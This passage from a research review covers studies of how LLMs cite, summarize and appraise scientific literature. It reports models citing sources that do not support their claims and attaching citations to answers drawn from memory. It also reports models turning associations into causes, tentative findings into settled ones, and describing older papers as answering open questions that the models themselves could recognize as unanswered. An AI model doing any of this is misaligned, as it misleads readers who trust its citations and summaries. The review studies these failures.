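Jeong had GLM-5.1 judge from the title and abstract of each real paper whether it supported the claim it was cited for. GLM-5.1 found full support for 37.4% of the citations, partial support for 46.7%, and no support for 15.9%, although Jeong's text elsewhere gives the partial share as 28.1%. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found no support, full or partial, for 10.6%.

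Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports. A program extracted each citation and fetched the page. It tested whether the link worked, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The judge found support for far fewer claims:

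| Model | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Newer models were not consistently better. Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.7%) scored above Sonnet 4.5 (51.8%). The stated sample is 130 queries, but each model's share of queries that produced a cited report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 queries per model. Small gaps between models may therefore be due to chance.

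More searching made the results worse. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, the judge found support for 78.6% of its claims. The share fell to 45.9% at ten calls and 16.7% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9% over the same range. The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues blame information overload, but their scoring may explain part of the drop. They checked each sentence against one source at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines findings from two papers can fail against both, even though it would count as supported under ALCE. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such sentences.

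*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that long research processes damage citations. It traced errors through three open-source agents in which some models summarize web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Summaries of single pages were usually sound. In one system, MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the summary sentences checked had a mistake. In another, Nvidia's AI-Q, 70.8% of the sentences in the notes had one. But notes don't always reach the final report, and the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that appeared there. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its inputs didn't support. In the rest, it had the information but dropped a citation, gave an incomplete set of citations, or relied on a passage that had none. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material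 and giving it original excerpts instead of notes raised citation recall by about five percentage points.

Commercial agents also vary in how often their citations support their claims. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, tested public search engines and deep research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. The cited page supported the statement for 79.1% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode, 72.3% from You.com's agent, 62.1% from Microsoft's Copilot and 58.0% from Perplexity's agent. For Gemini's agent, the figure is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text.

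DeepTRACE also counts relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, whether cited or not. These made up 12.5% of the relevant statements from GPT-5's agent and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. The Perplexity figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Its reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% implies three or four correct citations per report. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and almost none of those were supported, so nearly all the correct citations would have to be on statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

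*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier medical audit, SourceCheckup. According to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

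More recent models still often cite passages that don't fully support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, using four clinical guidelines as sources. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotation by itself fully supported only 37.1% of them. The share of fully supported claims was 75.6% for GPT-5.4 and 73.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

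Most of Opus 5's failures were omissions. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, but its quotation covered only the dose and the purpose, not the 12 weeks. When a judge searched the guideline sections given to the model, it found the missing support for most such claims, which raised Opus 5's figure to 85.1%. The Claude models also wrote longer sentences, which are harder to cover with a quotation, but they scored below GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Telling models to quote support for every point in the sentence improved most models' scores.

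### Why the rates differ so much

These audits all measure something called support, but they compare different things:

| Audit | System | What the judge compared | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with search | Statement and cited web sources | About 70% of statements |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 deep research | Statement and each cited page | 79% of citations |
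| Onweller and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Sentence and each cited page | 77% of pairs |
| Jeong | Three downloadable models | Claim and abstract | 37% fully, 47% partly |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Claim and quoted words only | 37% fully, 61% partly |

The strictness of the grading has the largest visible effect on scores. Opus 5's score rises from 37.1% to 97.7% on the same answers if partial support counts. Both scores are valid, but a clinician who wants to check a dose at a glance needs the strict one, while somebody asking whether the model makes things up would learn more from the lenient one.

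The unit of counting matters almost as much. If 90% of statements are supported and each response contains ten statements, only about 35% of responses will be fully supported (0.9¹⁰, assuming errors are independent). This is how Wu and colleagues could find that most responses were not fully supported even though most of GPT-4o's statements were. Averages also depend on weighting. Jeong's 15.9% weights each citation equally, and DeepSeek-V4 supplied most of the citations. Weighting each model equally raises the figure to about 30%, because GLM-5.1 did very badly on a small sample of 97 citations.

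The scorer must also decide which sentences a citation covers. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the model may have meant it only for the last one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied each citation only to the nearest claim. Applying a citation to more sentences gives it more chances to fail but leaves fewer sentences counted as uncited.

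A judge that sees only part of a source may miss the text that supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, often less than a paper's introduction, when judging whether they were on topic. It is unclear from their description whether the same limit applied to the support check. If it did, the judge would have missed any support in a paper's results section. Abstracts also omit many details, but this doesn't seem to explain Jeong's result, because a judge with the full text of 149 papers still found no support in 16.1% of cases. Some pages can't be checked at all, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out the roughly 15% they couldn't retrieve.

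The subject of the question also makes a difference. Jeong contrasts the 0.7% rate of missing identifiers in biomedicine with an earlier study of mathematical writing, in which about 54% of references were fabricated. The models in the two studies may not have had the same tools, so the field is only one possible reason for the gap. Rao and colleagues give a cleaner comparison because they asked the same models questions from 32 fields. Of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave, 4.0% were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. Gemini 2.5 Pro's healthcare figure was 5.3%.

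### How well can judges and experts check support?

Almost all of these rates depend on an LLM judge, so the judge's errors affect them. LLM judges often agree well with people on clear tasks. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of SourceCheckup, GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge, which only had to compare a sentence with a short quotation. Two members of their team labeled 70 cases without seeing the judge's answers. The judge's kappas with them were 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their kappa with each other (0.85).

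Judges agree less with human labels when the source is long or the labels are more complicated. The judge in Hirsch and colleagues' study, which had to classify the type of error as well as detect it, matched the human labels in 76% of cases (kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the human annotators). For whole web pages, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between their judge and human labels on 100 checks.

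Two models can also agree with each other more than with people. Jeong's two judges had a kappa of 0.755 with each other on whether a paper supported a claim, but in a small check their kappas with human labels were only 0.29 and 0.51. The people had no medical expertise and flagged fewer citations as wrong than the judges did. They may have missed errors that an expert would catch, so Jeong treats the 15.9% as provisional until experts have checked it.

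Judges also differ in how readily they reject a citation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations on citations in legal writing, some of which didn't support the point they were cited for. On the hard cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of the bad citations but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 54.0% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the good ones. GPT-4o caught 79.6% but wrongly flagged half of the good ones.

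Simple arithmetic shows what such error rates would do to an audit. A judge reports the bad citations it catches plus the good ones it wrongly flags. If 10% of citations are bad, Gemini 3.1 Pro would report 0.10 × 0.827 + 0.90 × 0.119, or about 19%. The same calculation for both models gives:

| Citations that are bad | Gemini 3.1 Pro would report | Claude Opus 4.6 would report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
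| 40% | 40% | 25% |

Even when Opus 4.6 reports the right total of 10%, nearly half of the citations it flags are good. An audit can therefore get the overall rate about right but still be a poor guide to which citations to distrust. Error rates on medical papers may be quite different, but the same arithmetic applies.

Human experts aren't a perfect standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in deep research reports on questions in their fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among these and planted errors in 120 of them, such as a reversed cause or a misattributed citation. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly. Marking all of them "unsupported" would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the planted errors.

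The specialists did much better when they reviewed a model's verdict and reasons. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly capable checking agents. In the first round, they corrected many of their own mistakes after seeing correct verdicts, and wrong ones seldom misled them. But when they and the agent were both wrong at first, they never found the right answer.

The specialists had to test each claim against the wider literature as well as its cited source, which is harder than checking citation support alone. The 60.8% therefore doesn't measure how often an expert would misjudge whether a single paper supports a single sentence, but it does show that one expert's labels are a weak answer key for long reports. Huang and colleagues' checking agent scored 87.2% with GPT-5, but the benchmark may favor it, because the specialists revised the labels partly in response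 to the same agent's earlier verdicts. Excluding the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set lacked support. The rate for whole reports is probably lower, because the researchers chose important and risky claims to check.

### How often do human authors get it wrong?

Human authors also cite papers that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations in medical publications, and estimated that 16.9% of citations were wrong in some way (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these errors were major (8.0% of all citations), which usually means that the claim seriously misrepresents the source or isn't supported by it. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not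 improved since the 1980s.

These figures also depend on the unit of counting. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%. Some of the studies it covered had counted errors per reference, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When Jergas and Baethge adjusted for this in 2025, the estimate for the same 28 studies fell to 17.0%.

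The fairest comparison for Jeong's wrong-paper rate of 10.6% to 15.9% is the human rate of major errors, 8.0%. By that measure, the three models did somewhat worse than human authors. Comparing the total human error rate of 16.9% with the 63% of Opus 5's claims that lacked full support from a quotation would be misleading, because people who check published papers can read the whole source and don't usually count an incomplete quotation as an error.

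The human studies cover citations published between 1984 and 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT's release. Citations in more recent papers may be worse, since Topaz and colleagues found thousands of suspected fabricated references in a separate audit of published biomedical papers.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A source may support a claim that the model reached in some other way. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) draws on work by Wallat and colleagues that separates a citation's correctness (the source supports the claim) from its faithfulness (the model got the claim from the source). Wallat and colleagues altered documents to test whether one open model's citations reflected what it had used. In up to 57% of cases, the model had attached the citation to an answer that came from elsewhere.

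Evidence from a model's internal workings suggests the same conclusion. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who traced how a model that retrieves documents decides to cite. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

Walters and colleagues used facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive, so an outdated answer suggests that the model relied on memory or on an old page. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal in August 2026. PayPal had changed its chief executive in March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing PayPal's own website.

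Luna answered 93.5% of plain questions correctly with its normal web search, and only 2.6% of its graded answers across all the tasks cited a page that contradicted them. But in 53.6% of the cases where it searched, it opened no pages and relied on the short extracts in the search results. Readers who see a citation in such an answer may think the model has read the page when it has seen only a sentence or two.

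Reading the page seems to help models avoid outdated answers. Across seven model configurations that received the same search results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Weaker models tended to open fewer pages, which may explain part of this gap. In a more direct test with 50 outdated claims about sport, Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable Google model, accepted 14 when it had to find the right page itself and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

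A model may answer from memory even when the page is in its prompt. The much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims under the same conditions. The researchers examined its internal activations on questions about players who had changed clubs. Even when it answered wrongly, the page had influenced the model. The new club ranked above the old one for part of the computation, but the old club ranked higher in the final layers.

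These tests can detect reliance on memory only when memory and source disagree. When they agree, the citation looks correct whether or not the model used the source. This limits what a reader can learn by grading the cited study, because if the answer came from memory, a serious flaw in the study might not change it.

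## Do models' summaries claim more than their sources show?

A source can be real and relevant while the sentence that cites it still goes too far. Readers easily miss this, because the link leads to a paper on the right subject with a result that points the right way. Overstatement takes four common forms:

- Association told as cause. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the case of an abstract on women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. Each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk".
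- A result in one group told as general. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, describe a trial in children with one type of prolonged seizure, which an answer cited for a claim about patients with prolonged seizures generally.
- A tentative finding told as settled. In Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the X-ray showed. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.
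- A limit or a null result left out. A trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar in this group, without the doses, the 26 weeks or the null result.

### Can models detect a claim that is too strong?

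Wang and colleagues built a test of this called ForceBench. Each of its 198 items has a passage and two claims, one that the passage warrants and a version of it that is slightly too strong. For example, a passage puts the number of people each Ebola patient infects at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim puts it at 2.0. An LLM judge scores each claim separately and passes the item only if it gives the stronger claim a lower score, so a tie is a failure.

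When asked only whether the passage supported the claim, four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1) failed 47.2% of the time. When asked whether the evidence was strong enough for the claim's wording, they failed 24.5% of the time. With a prompt that listed irrelevant criteria, they failed 50.9% of the time, so the improvement came from asking about strength, not from a more elaborate prompt.

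A program that counted the words shared by the claim and the passage failed on only 32.8% of the items, fewer than the judges did with the ordinary prompt. This comparison makes the judges look worse than they are, because they could give only three scores, so ties were likely, while word counts seldom tie. With the stricter prompt, a judge could score each claim only 0 or 1, and the average gap between the two claims' scores was 0.754. Since the judges passed 75.5% of the items, they must almost never have preferred the stronger claim, and nearly all their failures must have been ties or unusable answers.

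With the ordinary prompt, the judges did best when the stronger claim turned an association into a cause, and worse when it changed a hedge, a date or a number. Wang and colleagues chose passages with clear limits that a claim could exceed, so the failure rates don't measure how often models overstate claims in ordinary answers.

### How often do models overstate when they write?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 already had such a conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had more:

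| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The definition is broad enough to count a change from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a summary of a coffee trial, a change many readers would accept as fair. But its breadth doesn't explain the large gaps between models, since the study applied the same definition to all of them. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that most of the newer models overgeneralized more than the older ones. They collected the last summaries in March 2025, so even the newer models are now well out of date.

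Belem and colleagues tested more recent models on a narrower task. The models rewrote single sentences, either scientific findings in the style of The New York Times or radiologists' observations in other words. GPT-5.4 mini then judged, without knowing which text was the original, whether the rewrite expressed more or less certainty:

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
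|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models strengthened radiology sentences more often than they weakened them. GPT-5.4 did the opposite in the news task, so recent models don't consistently overstate. The measure is also noisy. People who compared such pairs agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the judge came closer to their average view than a typical person did.

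When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences, each time starting from its previous version, 20% were more certain after one pass and 40% after five. An agent that summarizes a page, turns the summary into notes and then writes a report might have a similar problem, though Belem and colleagues didn't test one. With whole abstracts, five smaller or older models strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. The researchers haven't yet checked the whole-abstract scoring against human judgments.

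The purpose of the request also affects how cautious models are. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on correlations between companies' use of AI and their business results. The data could not establish a cause. When the request had an academic framing, 91.7% to 100% of responses withheld a causal judgment. When the user wanted practical advice on the same data, 6.7% to 18.3% did. Asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases, so they could evidently recognize the problem. Okumura counts a response as cautious only if it explains why the evidence falls short, so some of the failures may have left causation unmentioned rather than gotten it wrong.

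The most recent models also make claims about sources that they can recognize as wrong. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers that the models could not see, so the right answer was no. In 43 cases, the models described an older paper as answering or nearly answering the question, and an independent check by GPT-6 Astra found 34 of these descriptions wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions.

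The share of wrong descriptions is high partly because few older papers closely matched these questions. A larger set of questions gives a more general figure. Zyskind made most of them by altering questions that published papers had answered. When three of the models cited a paper that differed from one of these questions in several important ways, they called it a near match 18% to 24% of the time.

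Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones were better at judging whether a question was open, but they also had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers (the correlation between capability and this gap was 0.81). When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Its other answers mostly acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having done most of the research needed to answer it.

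### Do people do better?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where doctors summarize new research for other doctors. The doctors' summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of a summary containing such conclusions were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the doctors (95% interval 3.1 to 7.7).

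Journalists and press officers are a less demanding comparison. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which around 30% of findings were inflated in media coverage. They also applied their own judge to published news sentences about the same findings that the models had been given to rewrite. Certainty had risen or fallen in 23.9% of the news sentences, compared with 46% to 70% of the rewrites by the three models in the table above. The comparison is rough because the journalists were writing real articles, not following an instruction to rewrite one sentence.

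Scientists often overstate their results before any model summarizes them. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 60% of abstracts for trials with no significant main result contain "spin", wording that makes the treatment look better than the results justify. In one breast cancer trial, the new drug did not significantly delay the disease compared with the old one, but the abstract concluded that the new drug was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it.

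Yun and colleagues tested 22 models, none newer than early 2025, on 30 cancer abstracts with spin and a neutral rewrite of each. In an earlier study, experts had rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher out of 10 when they read the version with spin. All 22 models showed a larger difference. This was true even of models that detected spin well when asked, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which classified 97% of the abstracts correctly.

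The models also wrote plain-language summaries, and three of the models then rated the benefit each summary described. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. The raters were susceptible to spin themselves, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the experiment shows a limit of the tests by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Belem and colleagues. Those tests use the source's own wording as the standard, so a model that faithfully copied an exaggerated abstract would pass.

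### What happens across a whole literature?

Summaries can also overstate how much research exists and how far it agrees. In November 2026, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* compared AI tools with a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. According to the review, 18 of the articles discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it only in passing.

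In the interpreting step, three tools received all 102 articles and filled in a database with one row for each. They all recognized the 18 substantial articles but also classed many passing mentions as substantial:

| Tool | Passing mentions classed as substantial | Kappa with the review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 66 of 84 (79%) | 0.09 |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 65 of 84 (77%) | 0.09 |
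| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 0.34 |

Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code supplied for the database appeared word for word in the article, as did 94 of NotebookLM's 101. Even so, the database would have made the literature on the plume look several times larger than it is, an error that a reader who checked only the quotations would have missed.

In the synthesis step, each tool wrote a review organized around ten themes, and two experts scored the reviews without knowing which tool wrote each one. One expert, who had led the published review, gave the tools average scores of 3.7 to 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy. The other gave 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight.

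Both experts objected to what the tools wrote about where the literature agrees. The prompt told the tools not to describe anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM's review claimed "absolute consensus" on one point. One expert remarked that all three tools used unusually strong language in this part. One review also described the plume as moist, an error that appears in several of the articles and that the tool evidently accepted because it was repeated. Carlson and Ludlam, who first described the mechanism in 1968, defined the plume as a layer of dry air.

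The test covered one topic and ran each tool once. The two experts gave the same score only 24% of the time. The classification result is better supported because it comes from 84 separate articles, though one research team decided which mentions counted as passing.

### Why do models overstate?

The most common explanation is that training rewards confident, simple prose. People who rate answers during training may prefer a clear claim to a careful one, so the model learns to make clear claims. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, who compared models before and after this kind of training and found that a preference for expressions of certainty appeared afterwards. Human raters also penalized expressions of doubt. But that study tested question answering, and none of the experiments on summaries compares the same model before and after such training, so the explanation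 is plausible but untested for summaries. It would also need to explain why GPT-5.4 weakened news findings twice as often as it strengthened them.

Another possibility is that models overrate science in general. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, studied how laypeople, scientists and models interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't say how many people benefit. They suggest, also as a conjecture, that developers may train models to trust scientific sources to limit misinformation, and that models may then trust scientific claims too much.

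Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already believe. They found almost no correlation (about −0.1) between a model's own view of a claim and how it changed the claim's certainty.

Models may also overstate because they often read only abstracts. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had the model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly each section of papers from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Abstracts may also be getting bolder. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts became 22.8% less frequent after language models came into use.

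However, Thelwall did not examine any summaries, and abstracts can't be the whole explanation. The models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study made broader claims than the abstracts they summarized, and they also overgeneralized when they had the full article.

Researchers have tested prompts more directly, with mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. Belem and colleagues found that instructions to keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported reduced changes in certainty, but the remaining changes still tended to overstate it. An explicit instruction to preserve certainty removed most of this bias, but about 40%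 of the rewrites still differed from the original in certainty.

The two studies also conflict on the effect of randomness. Setting the models to choose their most likely words cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20% in the study by Belem and colleagues. The studies used different models and measured different things, so neither result is a safe basis for advice.

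Asking models about the strength of the evidence seems to work better than asking them for accuracy, and seems to work best as a separate step. Models examined existing claims under ForceBench's stricter prompt, after Okumura's request to reconsider, and in Zyskind's separate paper checks. In the Spanish plume test, the rule against claiming consensus applied while the tools were writing, and it failed.

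## Can models read a study's design and sample size correctly?

A model that overstates what a study found may still have read the study's details correctly. Many of the details that matter for quality are in the paper, including the design, the number of participants, how the researchers measured the outcome, whether they registered the study in advance, and who paid for it. Models seem to be better at finding these details than at judging whether they are good enough.

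Sample size illustrates the difference. The number of patients a trial needs in each group, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a trial tests whether a drug prevents relapses. If the drug cuts the proportion of patients who relapse from 30% to 20%, the trial needs about 290 patients per group to detect this effect reliably. If the drug cuts it only to 25%, the trial needs about 1,250 per group, and one with 300 per group would detect the effect only about 28% of the time. A model that correctly reads "300 per group" therefore can't determine whether 300 is enough without knowing the smallest benefit that would matter.

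### Can models find the facts?

Vowels and Cummins tested how well Kurate, their system for assessing studies, extracts facts from 30 trial protocols (plans written before a trial starts) and 30 papers reporting trial results. Experts had already marked the relevant passages. Kurate matched the experts on 91% of items in the protocols and 79% in the results papers:

| Information | Protocols | Results papers |
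|---|---|---|
| Treatment given | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Number of participants | 30 of 30 | 38 of 46 |
| Definition of the outcome | 24 of 30 | 26 of 29 |
| Justification of the sample size | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Confidence intervals | – | 19 of 30 |
| Who funded the study | 17 of 28 | 22 of 27 |

The number of participants is harder to extract from a results paper because the paper may report several such numbers. A trial might randomize 400 people, lose 60 and analyze 340. Some of the mismatches also come from the benchmark itself, since 88 of its 120 numerical passages from results papers contain more than one number.

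On AC1, Kurate scored 0.94 for protocols and 0.81 for results papers, while a single expert scored 0.89 against the experts' agreed labels. The comparison may favor Kurate because its scores cover only 9 questions for protocols and 15 for results papers, and the expert's score covers all 119 questions in the benchmark.

Dun, Couperus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality*, had GPT-4o check 110 health-economic papers against 26 items from CHEERS, a checklist of what such papers should report. For each item, the model answered yes or no, explained its answer and quoted the paper. Two reviewers then rated every answer and found no invented content. However, their ratings differed for 25.3% of the 2,860 answers, and their agreement on individual items, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.07 to 0.43.

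Because the reviewers disagreed so often, Dun and colleagues report the model's accuracy as a range. It was right 94.7% of the time by the more favorable of each pair of ratings and 72.3% by the less favorable. Only the higher figure counts correct answers with inadequate support, and including them raises the lower figure to 77.6%.

In most of its mistakes, GPT-4o marked a checklist item as missing when the paper reported it. By the less favorable ratings, this accounted for 554 of its 641 errors. The true error rate could be higher, because the reviewers checked the model's answers instead of filling in the checklist themselves, which makes it easy to accept a plausible wrong answer. CHEERS also measures reporting, so a paper can describe a poor sample clearly and still pass.

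### Do models judge the facts as experts do?

*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of quality ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,423 papers with MERSQI, an 18-point scale covering six domains. For 97% of the papers, two reviewers had rated the paper independently and then agreed on the human score. Most of these scores had never been published, so the models can't have memorized those.

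The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which suits numerical scores better than kappa does. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers:

ICC = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance between raters + remaining error)

The variance between raters is high if one rater is consistently more generous. Suppose a human gives four papers 8, 10, 12 and 14 points, and a model scores each paper two points higher. The ordinary correlation would be 1, but the ICC would be 0.77. If the human scores were instead 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the model's were still two points higher, the ICC would fall to 0.45. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters disagree or that the papers have similar scores.

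Across domains and models, the ICC ranged from 0.24 to 0.81. It was highest for study design and type of data, which papers often state outright, and lowest for data analysis, sampling and validity evidence (whether the researchers showed that their test measures what it is supposed to). The models rated validity evidence far more generously than the humans did, and sampling more strictly.

Analysis and validity require judgment, so it makes sense that agreement was lower there. This explanation fits sampling less well, because MERSQI scores sampling on the number of institutions and the response rate, which are facts, though readers may have to calculate the response rate themselves. MERSQI doesn't score the number of participants, so the low agreement on sampling is little evidence of whether models can read that number correctly.

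The models look better on total scores than on separate domains. The ICC for the total was 0.65 to 0.69, and GPT-5 averaged 11.65 points, compared with 11.79 for the humans. A model that is too strict in one domain and too generous in another can still get the total right. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged higher, at 12.72, and was most generous to the papers that humans scored lowest, which is a serious fault in a tool for screening out weak studies.

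Current models might do better. Aldalou and colleagues set GPT-5 to its minimal level of reasoning, used one unrefined prompt for all three models, and gave them the papers' text without interpreting the figures. The human scores are also an imperfect standard, because one research team supplied more than 1,000 of them.

The choice of scale also affects agreement. Zhou and Hu (2025), in *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, compared ratings by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and human reviewers on 91 sports-science papers. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 for an item if all three raters agree and about 0.92 if one dissents. The average was 0.17 for PEDro, a simple yes-or-no scale for trials, so the raters were split on about 18% of items. For AMSTAR 2, a more complicated scale for systematic reviews, the average was 0.70, so they were split on between 44% and 76% of items, which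 Zhou and Hu call "moderately high" consistency. The dissenter could be a model or the human, so these figures don't measure how often each model matched the human rating.

### What is lost when a model sees only the abstract?

A model that searches the web may read only a study's abstract. *Generative large language models for transparent artificial intelligence in clinical research* (Zhou, 2025) tested what difference this makes, using 800 papers that experts at McMaster University had classified as rigorous or not. GPT-4o and o3-mini judged each paper against nine criteria, including random allocation, at least ten people per group completing the study, and outcome data for at least 80% of participants. A paper had to meet all nine to count as rigorous.

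Zhou compared the two models with BioLinkBERT, a smaller model trained on 42,575 papers with expert labels. The last column of the table is the correlation with the experts' classification.

| Model | What it read | Rigorous papers accepted | Other papers rejected | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Title and abstract | 4.3% | 98.8% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | Full text | 96.0% | 42.2% | 0.43 |
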